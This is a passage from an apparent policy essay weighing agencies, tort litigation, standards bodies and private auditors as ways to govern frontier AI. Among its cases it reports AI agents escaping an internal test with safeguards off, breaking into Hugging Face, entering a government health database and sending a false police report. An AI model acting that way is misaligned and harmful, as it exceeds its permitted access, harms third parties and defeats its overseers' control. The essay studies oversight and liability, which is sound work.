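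In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively about the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that approval regulation would fit frontier AI poorly in several ways if governments copied it too simply. The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug's chemical formula stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain its model or connect it to new tools, and a customer can build something quite different with it. Requiring a new application for every change would overwhelm the agency, but if it required none, its approval might apply to a model that no longer existed.

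Carpenter and Ezell also doubted that officials could estimate a model's risks well enough. A drug trial compares outcomes in patients who take a drug and patients who don't, but nobody can run a trial of engineered pandemics. A model can also harm people who have never used it, whereas a drug mostly harms those who take it. And responsibility for a model's effects is divided among those who train, adapt and deploy it. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, and they thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could reduce some of these problems.

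A rule that applied only to a product's release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test inside the company. The FDA's control over human trials is therefore a better precedent than its control over sales. An agency could require developers to get permission before testing an agent's hacking skills with the safeguards off. The agency would have to answer quickly, or developers would run fewer of the tests that reveal dangerous abilities.

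Interest groups also have more reason to capture an agency if it can refuse applications. Large developers could support an expensive application process because smaller rivals can't afford it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that this is the main danger, since large technology companies have more often exploited existing rules than sought new ones to keep out rivals. It gives equal weight to the risk that lawyers, media companies, universities and other groups that AI might put out of business could press a central regulator to hold back useful models. That could harm the public even if developers had no influence over the agency.

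### Remedies for capture

Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and policy work, so that fewer experts depend on developers for money. Governments could also pay groups to represent the public in rule-making. A tax of 5 cents a year on each of 100 million households would raise $5 million annually, enough for a team of engineers and lawyers to attend the early meetings that public interest groups usually miss. Because taxes are compulsory, this avoids the free riding that Olson described. But officials would choose which groups to pay, and they might prefer those that criticise them least.

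A public advocate is an official who argues for people who take no part in a decision themselves. Many American states have one to represent households when electricity companies ask to raise their prices. For frontier AI, an advocate with a security clearance could read a confidential safety case and challenge it, which a journalist or an ordinary nonprofit could not. She would still have to decide what the public wants, and households have an interest in better medicine as well as safety. A government that found her troublesome could also cut her budget or replace her.

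Disclosing contacts is cheaper, and it let Krawiec count meetings on the Volcker rule. She found, though, that the financial industry dominated those meetings even while the agencies were publishing their logs. Disclosure can embarrass an official into inviting someone else, but it doesn't pay for that person's time. Disclosure would help more if agencies published the logs, and the documents companies gave them, while a rule was still in draft, so that critics could respond before officials settled on a proposal.

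Groups with little money may gain influence by choosing their methods carefully. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* cites the political scientist Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies respond more to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A joint comment from hospitals, unions and security researchers might therefore achieve more than thousands of form letters. Legislators could help by writing deadlines into a safety statute and letting outsiders sue when the agency misses them. A small nonprofit could afford such a lawsuit even if it could not afford to argue with a developer's engineers about how to isolate an AI agent.

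## Courts: rules made through liability

Someone who sues a developer over an injury usually wants money, but the ruling can become a rule that other developers follow. Most such suits rest on tort law, which lets people collect money from those who wrongfully harmed them, even if they had no contract. A nonprofit can also ask a judge to make an agency write a rule by suing over a missed deadline.

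### From an injury to a rule

Suppose AI agents escape from a developer's test and shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Her family sues. The developer will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the family would have no claim even if it proved every fact it alleges. Judges make a good deal of law at this stage, because they have to decide what legal duty a developer owes to strangers before any witness testifies.

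If the case proceeds, each side can use discovery to demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath. The family could ask for the records of an alert like the one on 27 June, and a judge would decide what the developer had to hand over. METR's investigators, by contrast, read OpenAI's transcripts within limits that OpenAI chose. But judges often let companies keep trade secrets out of the public file, so other potential victims may never see the evidence.

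Most lawsuits that get this far end in a settlement, which pays the family but leaves the legal question open. If the case goes to trial, the verdict binds only the two sides, while an appeals court's published opinion binds the trial courts below it. Other developers may change their practices before any appeal. If a jury thinks a careful developer would have kept the test off any machine that could reach the internet, other developers' lawyers and insurers will tell them to do the same, because they would have to explain in the next lawsuit why they hadn't.

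### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

To win a negligence claim, the family must prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, was less careful than it should have been, and caused her death as a result. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent. So the family has to identify a precaution the developer skipped and show that it was worth taking. If nobody yet knows how to make such a test safe, the developer may have taken every known precaution and owe nothing.

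Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and argues for treating frontier AI development similarly. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, though millions of people use chatbots, which might count against his argument. A developer that must pay for every accident has a reason to invent new precautions, or to postpone a test it can't yet make safe.

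Product liability makes a seller pay for injuries caused by a defective product, and the defect can be a flawed design or a failure to warn. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That rule would help people suing AI developers, who know far more about their designs than the people they injure. Plaintiffs often combine several legal theories. Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit that represents families, describes a father's suit over his son's suicide that claims both strict product liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn.

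Product liability law would probably not help the patient's family much, because the developer was testing its agents and had not sold them. The family would have to prove negligence or persuade a judge that the test was abnormally dangerous.

### Which injuries reach a court

Many injured people pay their lawyers a contingency fee, a share of the award that the lawyer collects only after winning. The decision to sue then depends largely on the lawyer, who will take the case if

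w × f × s > k

A lawyer paid a share of the award will take a case if the expected fee, which is the chance of winning times the lawyer's share times the award, exceeds the cost of the case. Suppose a suit against a developer costs $250,000, mostly for expert witnesses, the chance of winning is 30%, and the lawyer keeps a third of the award. The lawyer would accept a $3 million claim, with an expected fee of $300,000, but refuse a $300,000 claim, with an expected fee of $30,000. The lawyer would refuse any claim below $2.5 million, although a loss of $300,000 would ruin many families.

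Class actions can make much smaller claims worth bringing. If a million people each lost $50 to the same fraud, a lawyer who took 25% of a $50 million award would earn $12.5 million, so a 30% chance of winning would justify spending $3 million on the case. But the lawyer has to show that the claims are similar enough to try together, which is hard if criminals used several developers' models and told each victim a different story. Developers can also make their own customers give up the right to join a class action, because the Supreme Court allowed companies to enforce such terms in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011).

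Liability law provides no remedy for some losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let nearby businesses recover income they had lost after a huge gas leak, because the leak had not injured their owners or damaged their property. A shop that lost a week's sales because an AI agent had disabled its bank might also be unable to recover the lost income.

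Komesar's *Injuries and Institutions* examines tort reform, meaning proposals to limit what injured people can win. Komesar agreed that the tort system is very expensive and can badly distort behaviour, but thought those faults revealed surprisingly little about which reforms would help. That depends on how readily the threat of a suit deters people, whether they can insure, how likely victims are to sue, and how much victims could achieve through politics instead, all of which vary with the kind of injury.

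By these tests, courts are fairly well suited to handling a death that follows long conversations with a chatbot. The family has a great deal at stake, knows which company made the chatbot and may have the transcripts, and the company can pay. The family would have had little influence over a statute beforehand. Courts are poorly suited to handling a slight rise in fraud across the whole country, or an engineered pandemic, for which the developer probably could not pay.

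Komesar also noticed that calls for tort reform are often strongest where the existing system does the most good. This makes sense, since a company has little reason to lobby against suits that nobody brings. Some reforms replace a jury's award with a fixed schedule of damages or with fines, which he regarded as a transfer of power from juries and judges to legislatures and agencies. If lawsuits begin to cost AI developers serious money, such reforms would give the decision to bodies where developers are well represented but most injured families are not.

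### What the chatbot cases have decided

The lawsuits that have gone furthest concern chatbots and their users. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, partly because OpenAI designed it to please its users. Tech Justice Law filed three more suits in October. These cases raise questions about defect, duty and causation that would also come up after a catastrophe.

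The most important ruling on defect came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against another chatbot company. The court treated the chatbot as a product because the plaintiff had complained about specific features of its design. It was also not prepared to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The court let the claims go forward without finding that the design was defective. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". If a court agrees, the families could lose their product claims and have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

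OpenAI's defence in the suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University shows how a developer can dispute that it owed a duty of care. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. In October it asked the court to dismiss three of these suits. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI again denied that ChatGPT is a product and said chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. A developer whose model had helped someone make a pathogen would probably make much the same argument.

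Two recent California decisions in other industries suggest that judges are wary of creating broad new duties. Patients sued the drug company Gilead for delaying a safer version of an HIV medicine. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* reports that the state's Supreme Court rejected the claim because the patients did not say the drug they took was defective, and because decisions that were reasonable when the company made them might be judged in hindsight. A victim who argues that an AI developer should have released a safer model sooner may meet the same objection. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November an appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health. Organisations harmed indirectly by what a model does to other people may also struggle to win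 such claims.

Causation remains mostly untested. John Wihbey, a media professor quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, thinks it is "not that easy to prove" how a technology harmed a particular person, and would be surprised if these cases reshaped the industry as the tobacco settlements did. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue its suit alongside one that his mother's estate had filed in state court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge thought that whether ChatGPT caused her death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his, but he did not decide either one.

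Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The parents of a teenager who died of an overdose rely on this statute in their suit against OpenAI, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). Defendants can still argue that their model didn't cause the harm or that no one could have foreseen it, so the statute doesn't make developers strictly liable.

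State attorneys general have brought cases about more than individual deaths. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarises the state's allegation that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous advice. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, each in their own state's courts.

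These suits started with consumer protection, but some of the orders they seek would restrict frontier development itself. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the eight states want OpenAI to stop developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November. OpenAI answered that safety policies should apply to the whole industry. It has a point, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

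### Suits over escaped agents

Neither of the two main private suits over the 2026 agent incidents was brought by a victim of a break-in. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 29 September under California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer knowingly and without permission. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that employees or officers either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. LASST points to OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards and give its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that LASST relies on section 1714.46 to preempt the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. But defeating that argument would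 not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, so knowledge may be the hardest part of the case to prove.

LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit. LASST makes a similar argument, claiming that it diverted staff to educate regulators and the public. Because the law does not allow private plaintiffs to collect damages, LASST is seeking an order that would restrict how OpenAI develops its models.

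Four other nonprofits went much further on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the complaint cites incidents in which agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the nonprofits want an immediate order forbidding each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its current best.

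A judge who granted that order would alone be making a stricter rule than any American legislature has passed. Normally, only the parties would have presented evidence, and neither would represent patients awaiting a medicine that a better model might help discover, or developers abroad, whom the order would not bind. But unlike a damages suit, this kind of case could produce a rule before a catastrophe.

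### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, identifies two weaknesses in current American law. Victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Weil would apply strict liability and make punitive damages more widely available.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Weil, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for a developer to pay for or an insurer to cover. Weil would therefore use punitive damages to charge developers for that risk before a catastrophe happens, when a smaller accident shows that they have been taking it.

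Suppose that each year, a developer's way of testing agents has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $10 million in damage and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the catastrophe would be a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 million a year from the smaller accident and $10 million a year from the catastrophe. The developer could pay almost none of the $10 trillion, so ordinary damages give it a reason to spend only a little over $1 million a year on safety.

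A court could correct this by adding punitive damages to the award for the smaller accident:

punitive damages = (q × H) ÷ r

Here q is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, H is the harm it would do, and r is the yearly chance of the smaller accident. The formula simplifies the idea, and with these numbers it gives $100 million. The developer would then expect to pay about $11 million a year, so it would buy a $5 million precaution that removed both risks.

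The precaution might prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For example, the developer could spend $5 million on preventing its agents from interacting with any company likely to sue. Weil concedes that liability could encourage developers to eliminate these smaller accidents, which serve as warning shots, without reducing the larger risk much. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller accident would also tend to reduce the larger risk. That would help, but the court would have to estimate how much they would do so.

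The Constitution may also block such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. The award in this example is exactly ten times the damage. If the accident had done only $1 million in damage, the formula would still give roughly $100 million, a ratio of 100 to 1.

### Collecting after a catastrophe

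Many critics doubt that courts can control a risk whose worst outcome would destroy the defendant, and perhaps the courts too. Weil's punitive damages would address this problem only if a smaller accident happened first and someone sued over it. A dangerous capability that appeared suddenly might cause a catastrophe without a smaller accident first.

Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk he was to give (Harvard College, 2026). Insurance rewards precautions through lower premiums and gives injured people someone to collect from if the developer goes bankrupt.

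Compulsory insurance would do much less about the largest risks. According to the nonprofits' complaint that Athrappully describes, Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If the law required $20 billion of cover, an insurer would charge about $20,000 a year for a one-in-a-million chance of paying out the full amount, and would not send engineers to inspect a laboratory for that sum. It would charge about $1 million a year for the smaller accident, so its inspectors would look mainly for that risk. Weil's framework keeps punitive damages for the part of the risk that can't be insured.

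American nuclear law offers another model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant operators must buy private insurance and pay into a shared fund if any plant has a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the act generally caps the industry's liability at that amount. If AI developers had to share losses this way, each would have a reason to watch its competitors' safety practices, which it would understand better than most insurers do. But a similar cap would leave the public to bear any losses above it.

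### Juries and late rulings

Under Weil's formula, a jury has to estimate a probability that experts cannot measure. If the jurors in the example thought the chance of catastrophe was one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, they would award $1 billion instead of $100 million. Under strict liability, jurors don't have to decide what a careful developer would have done. They still have to decide whether the model caused the harm and how much the victim lost, as juries do in ordinary cases.

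An agency's engineers would probably make a better estimate than 12 jurors. But CAISI has little money to hire engineers and no power to make rules, while a jury hears experts from both sides under cross-examination. Any advantage for the agency would depend on Congress funding those engineers and on their hearing from people other than developers.

The courts' lateness is harder to excuse. Many of the chatbot suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024 and retired in February 2026, the same month the California court coordinated the cases. Any ruling on that model's design will come after people have stopped using it. The ruling could still affect later models if it requires developers to test how a chatbot responds to suicidal users. Developers may also change their conduct before any ruling because they expect to pay damages, which is how Weil thinks liability should mostly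 work.

Weil (2024) wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in response to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. Arbel, Tokson and Lin are closer to that view in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They consider existing legal doctrine badly equipped for highly capable AI and want oversight during research and development, though they count litigation among the useful tools. For catastrophic risk, Arbel, Tokson and Lin have the stronger argument, as long as someone creates the oversight. Weil's proposed changes to tort law would also need help from legislators or unusually bold judges, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a much milder form of liability.

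### The asbestos litigation

Asbestos is the usual example of a problem that courts should have left to others. It was a cheap insulating material whose fibres cause cancer and other lung diseases, often decades after exposure. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker and ruled that manufacturers must know as much about their product's dangers as an expert would. Many more claims followed, and dozens of companies went bankrupt. *Asbestos Litigation* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, RAND, 2005) estimates that about 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002, at a total cost of $70 billion, and that claimants kept only about 42 cents of each dollar spent.

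The political scientist Jeb Barnes, in *In Defense of Asbestos Tort Litigation* (2009), finds the litigation reasonable and in some ways exemplary. He describes a standard approach, legal process analysis, under which judges should act only when courts have an advantage over contracts, legislatures and agencies. By that test, using lawsuits to address a sprawling health crisis looks like a terrible mistake. Barnes argues that the test distorts the choice because it neglects how little policymakers know, the political limits on what they can do, and how branches of government share the work. His more favorable assessment takes these factors into account.

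The record of the other institutions supports him. The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court struck down most of the ban two years later, and the agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024. A bill to replace the lawsuits with a $140 billion trust fund failed in the Senate in 2006. Through discovery, plaintiffs obtained letters from the 1930s in which industry executives discussed keeping information about the disease out of print. An agency could have demanded such letters only if it had the power to do so and some reason to look for them.

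Anyone who says that courts should leave frontier AI to Congress or an agency therefore has to show that one of them will act. But the asbestos cases do not show that courts would act in time. Clarence Borel began working with insulation in 1936, sued in 1969 and died before his trial. Asbestos killed people slowly enough for his case to protect younger workers, and it causes a cancer, mesothelioma, that doctors can usually trace to it. An engineered pandemic might kill most of its victims before any family sued, and the pathogen might carry no sign of which model helped design it. A court could make a rule before such a disaster only if somebody sued over a smaller accident and refused to settle. Hugging Face had the best claim of that kind in 2026, but its chief executive asked for computing power instead of suing.

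## Standards bodies and private auditors

A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements or methods in enough detail for a company to follow and an inspector to check. Standards exist for bicycle helmets, lifts and credit cards. Engineers can write one for isolating AI agents as soon as enough of them agree to meet, whereas a court has to wait for someone to sue.

### From proposal to ballot

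CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, are private associations whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. If an engineer wanted a European standard on isolating AI agents, her national body could propose it, and the other members would vote on whether to start work. A working group of experts would then write a draft, often over several years. The experts are supposed to give their own professional opinions, but their employers usually pay for their time.

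Working groups decide by consensus, which in standards work means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, even if agreement isn't unanimous. A persistent objector can hold up a clause for months, and vaguer wording is often the quickest way to satisfy the objector. The national bodies then publish the draft for comment, usually for about 12 weeks, and vote on it. After the working group has dealt with the comments, the national bodies normally vote again on the final text.

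Anyone can comment on the published draft, much as anyone can comment on an American agency's proposed rule. By then, though, the experts have argued over every clause and will be reluctant to start again. The people who were in the working group when the first version was written have the most influence.

### How a voluntary document gains legal force

Legislators can give a voluntary standard legal force by treating anyone who follows it as complying with the law. The European Union has done this for product safety since the 1980s. Its legislators write broad requirements, and the European Commission asks standards bodies to work out the details. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act adopted this arrangement, as *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes, and the final Act kept it.

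When the Commission accepts a finished standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't.

The experts who write a voluntary standard can in effect make a rule for most of the industry. Suppose the law requires "adequate" isolation of agents during tests, and the standard specifies two independent barriers between an agent and the internet. A developer that uses two barriers can cite the standard to show that it complies. One barrier and a monitoring system may also comply, but the developer would have to argue that with its own evidence, to an official who may not be convinced. Most companies would therefore choose two barriers, even though the law doesn't require them to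 follow the standard.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, but people still generally had to buy a copy to read one. In 2024, in a case about toy safety, the court ruled that the public interest in free access to such standards outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests.

### The European AI committee

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. The standards cover AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices. They don't directly govern the training of frontier models, so JTC 21 is relevant here mainly as evidence of how well a standards body can handle AI.

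JTC 21 missed the deadline. International committees had already written AI standards that it might have adopted, but those mostly treat risk as a threat to an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21's experts therefore had to write much of the material from scratch and reach consensus on questions that engineers don't usually have to settle, such as how much risk of discrimination may remain in a hiring system.

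In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts could finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its first national vote could be published without a second. These changes saved months by removing some of the stages at which others could object. In November 2025, the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Companies could therefore gain time from a delay in a committee on which many of them sat, although nobody has shown that any of them caused the delay.

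Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and classified 55% as working for companies or consultancies. The rest included academics, officials and civil society representatives. Industry's majority was much smaller here than in the American studies of air pollution and banking rules, but a list of members doesn't show who drafted the text or attended every call. Company experts also disagree with each other. For example, a bank that buys an AI system may want stricter documentation than the company that sells it.

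### The price of a seat

Some national bodies charge experts a fee to join, but the larger cost is the experts' time. Suppose an expert spends half her working week on a standard for three years, which costs her employer €75,000 a year, or €225,000 in total. A developer that would have to spend €10 million to comply with a strict clause should send her if she can cut the clause's chance of adoption by more than 2.25 percentage points. A patients' group with an annual budget of €500,000 would have to spend 15% of its budget each year to send her, and would gain no money if the clause were adopted.

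Technical language also makes it harder to take part. A discrimination lawyer may know what a hiring system should never do, yet be unable to tell that a draft's definition of "bias" permits it. JTC 21 has five working groups, so one representative can't follow everything. Meetings are closed to outsiders and drafts circulate among members, so journalists have little to report.

The EU has tried to broaden participation in standards committees by funding underrepresented groups. Under a 2012 regulation, the Commission funds European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work. The consumer organisation ANEC and the European Trade Union Confederation have both taken part in JTC 21. Another EU programme, StandICT, gives small grants to individual European experts, who may come from universities or small firms. JTC 21 also created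 a group to make the committee more inclusive.

The funded organisations can speak and submit comments, but only the national bodies can vote. One well-prepared person can still have a lot of influence where decisions depend on consensus, because a chair can't easily ignore a serious objection. But an organisation with one expert can't contest as many clauses at once as a company with four, so it has to choose its objections carefully.

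Standards bodies offer technical expertise. An engineer who has built a sandbox knows how agents are likely to get out of it, and few legislators or judges do. Hadfield and Clark say governments rely on standards bodies because this knowledge is scarce. They also point to a democratic deficit, because many choices about AI involve values as well as engineering. For example, a committee that requires two barriers around an agent is also deciding how many escapes society should accept.

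Speed is a less convincing advantage. Standards bodies can revise a document without a parliamentary majority, but JTC 21 had been working for more than four years when its parent bodies resorted to emergency measures. A faster committee would probably have to consult fewer people.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, long before any committee could have written a standard for them. Legislators had provided for a substitute, a code of practice drafted under the supervision of the AI Office. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and just over nine months after the first meeting.

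Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part, including developers, academics, civil society groups and companies that build on other firms' models. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Participants could comment in writing on each of three drafts and speak at large online meetings. The chairs also held separate workshops for model developers.

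The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that these workshops gave the companies privileged access. The workshops had a practical purpose, since only a developer could tell the chairs whether a proposed test would take a day or six months. But a civil society group would have had to attend to hear the developer's answer and question it.

The first draft, published in November 2024, was partly an outline with open questions. It listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could consider, and civil society groups protested. The final version requires developers to assess four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological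 and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

That change suited developers, who had fewer compulsory assessments to do, but it also suited researchers who wanted the code to focus on catastrophes, so by itself it is weak evidence of industry influence. Other demanding provisions survived. Developers must still have qualified outside evaluators test the most capable models, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or its developer searches for an evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could become important because few organisations can do this work.

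Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the code has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Act grants a presumption of conformity only to developers who follow a standard. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, while other developers have to explain how they comply and can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. By not signing, Meta has therefore given up only an easier way to satisfy officials, and it remains subject to the same statutory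 duties and enforcement powers as other developers.

The code came out much faster than JTC 21's standards, probably because chairs appointed by a public body drafted it. They could listen to 1,000 participants and then decide, whereas a standards committee has to negotiate until opposition subsides. So participants depended more on the chairs' judgement and on who had the most access to them.

### What a private auditor adds

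Standards bodies write requirements for a whole industry, while an auditor examines one company and reports whether it meets a requirement from a statute, a standard or the company's own safety policy. If a developer followed none of the standard on isolating agents, nobody outside the company would know until an auditor checked or an agent escaped.

Auditors also make rules when the requirement is vague. If a statute calls for "adequate" isolation and no standard exists, the auditor has to choose a test, and developers will design their systems to pass it. An agency official who did this would normally have to publish a proposal and answer comments, while a private auditor need only satisfy the client and whoever licenses auditors.

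In most industries, the company being audited hires the auditor. A strict auditor may lose the client to a more lenient one, so competition between auditors can harm the public. Credit rating agencies are the usual example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate securities built from mortgages, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later collapsed.

### Regulatory markets

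Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete, because they think competition would attract money and talent into better methods of oversight. Hadfield is a legal scholar who was an adviser to OpenAI when they wrote the proposal, and Clark is a founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Each company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which and can switch.

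A private regulator might write rules and inspect premises, as an agency does. It might also build software that monitors a company's systems continuously, which Hadfield and Clark consider the main attraction. Governments rarely develop such tools and have trouble hiring the engineers who could. A private regulator could also obtain licences from several countries. A developer could then satisfy all of them through one set of inspections, while each country kept its own goals.

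The licence is supposed to prevent a race towards leniency. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and any that failed to deliver the required outcomes would lose the right to operate. Leniency still pays if

g > q × L

A private regulator profits from leniency if the clients it attracts bring in more each year than the regulator can expect to lose from having its licence revoked. Suppose one more developer would bring in $4 million of profit a year and the licence is worth $50 million. If the government has a 5% chance each year of discovering the leniency and revoking the licence, the expected yearly loss is $2.5 million, so leniency is profitable. The chance would have to exceed 8% to deter it.

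For self-driving cars, a government could probably manage 8%, because accidents are common enough to count, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. If each of five developers had a 0.1% chance a year of causing one, the government would expect to wait 200 years for the first. If a private regulator's lenient oversight made catastrophes ten times as likely, the expected wait would still be 20 years, and the evidence against the regulator would be a catastrophe it was supposed to prevent.

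The government would therefore have to check the private regulators' work directly. Hadfield and Clark suggest auditing samples and staging attacks on systems that a private regulator has approved. An official could, for instance, hide a known flaw in a test environment and see who finds it. Competitors would also have a reason to expose a rival that cheats. These are good methods, but they require the government to have some of the expertise it hired private regulators to provide. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments may fail to invest in oversight. They cite the rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight, and Boeing's 737 MAX, whose crashes followed repeated warnings that the American aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate.

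Frontier AI also has too few developers for this market to work as designed. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. But only five to ten American firms produce frontier models, so there might be almost as many private regulators as firms for them to regulate. Three regulators competing for five developers would have fewer than two clients each on average, and losing one client could cost a regulator half its revenue. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI. The proposal would work much better for the thousands of companies that use AI in banking or medicine.

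### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom, adapted regulatory markets to frontier AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. His version is voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would write safety and security standards, certify developers that meet them and audit each one every year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm that its users cause by misusing its models.

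Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone system. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because nobody could run a network if they had to pay for all the harm customers did with it. He would keep developers liable for what they do themselves, including harm from a model that escapes during an internal test, so OpenAI would have had no protection from a suit over the Hugging Face break-in. Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers would lose the protection too.

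To discourage lenient certification, he proposes that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it certified should lose protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lenient.

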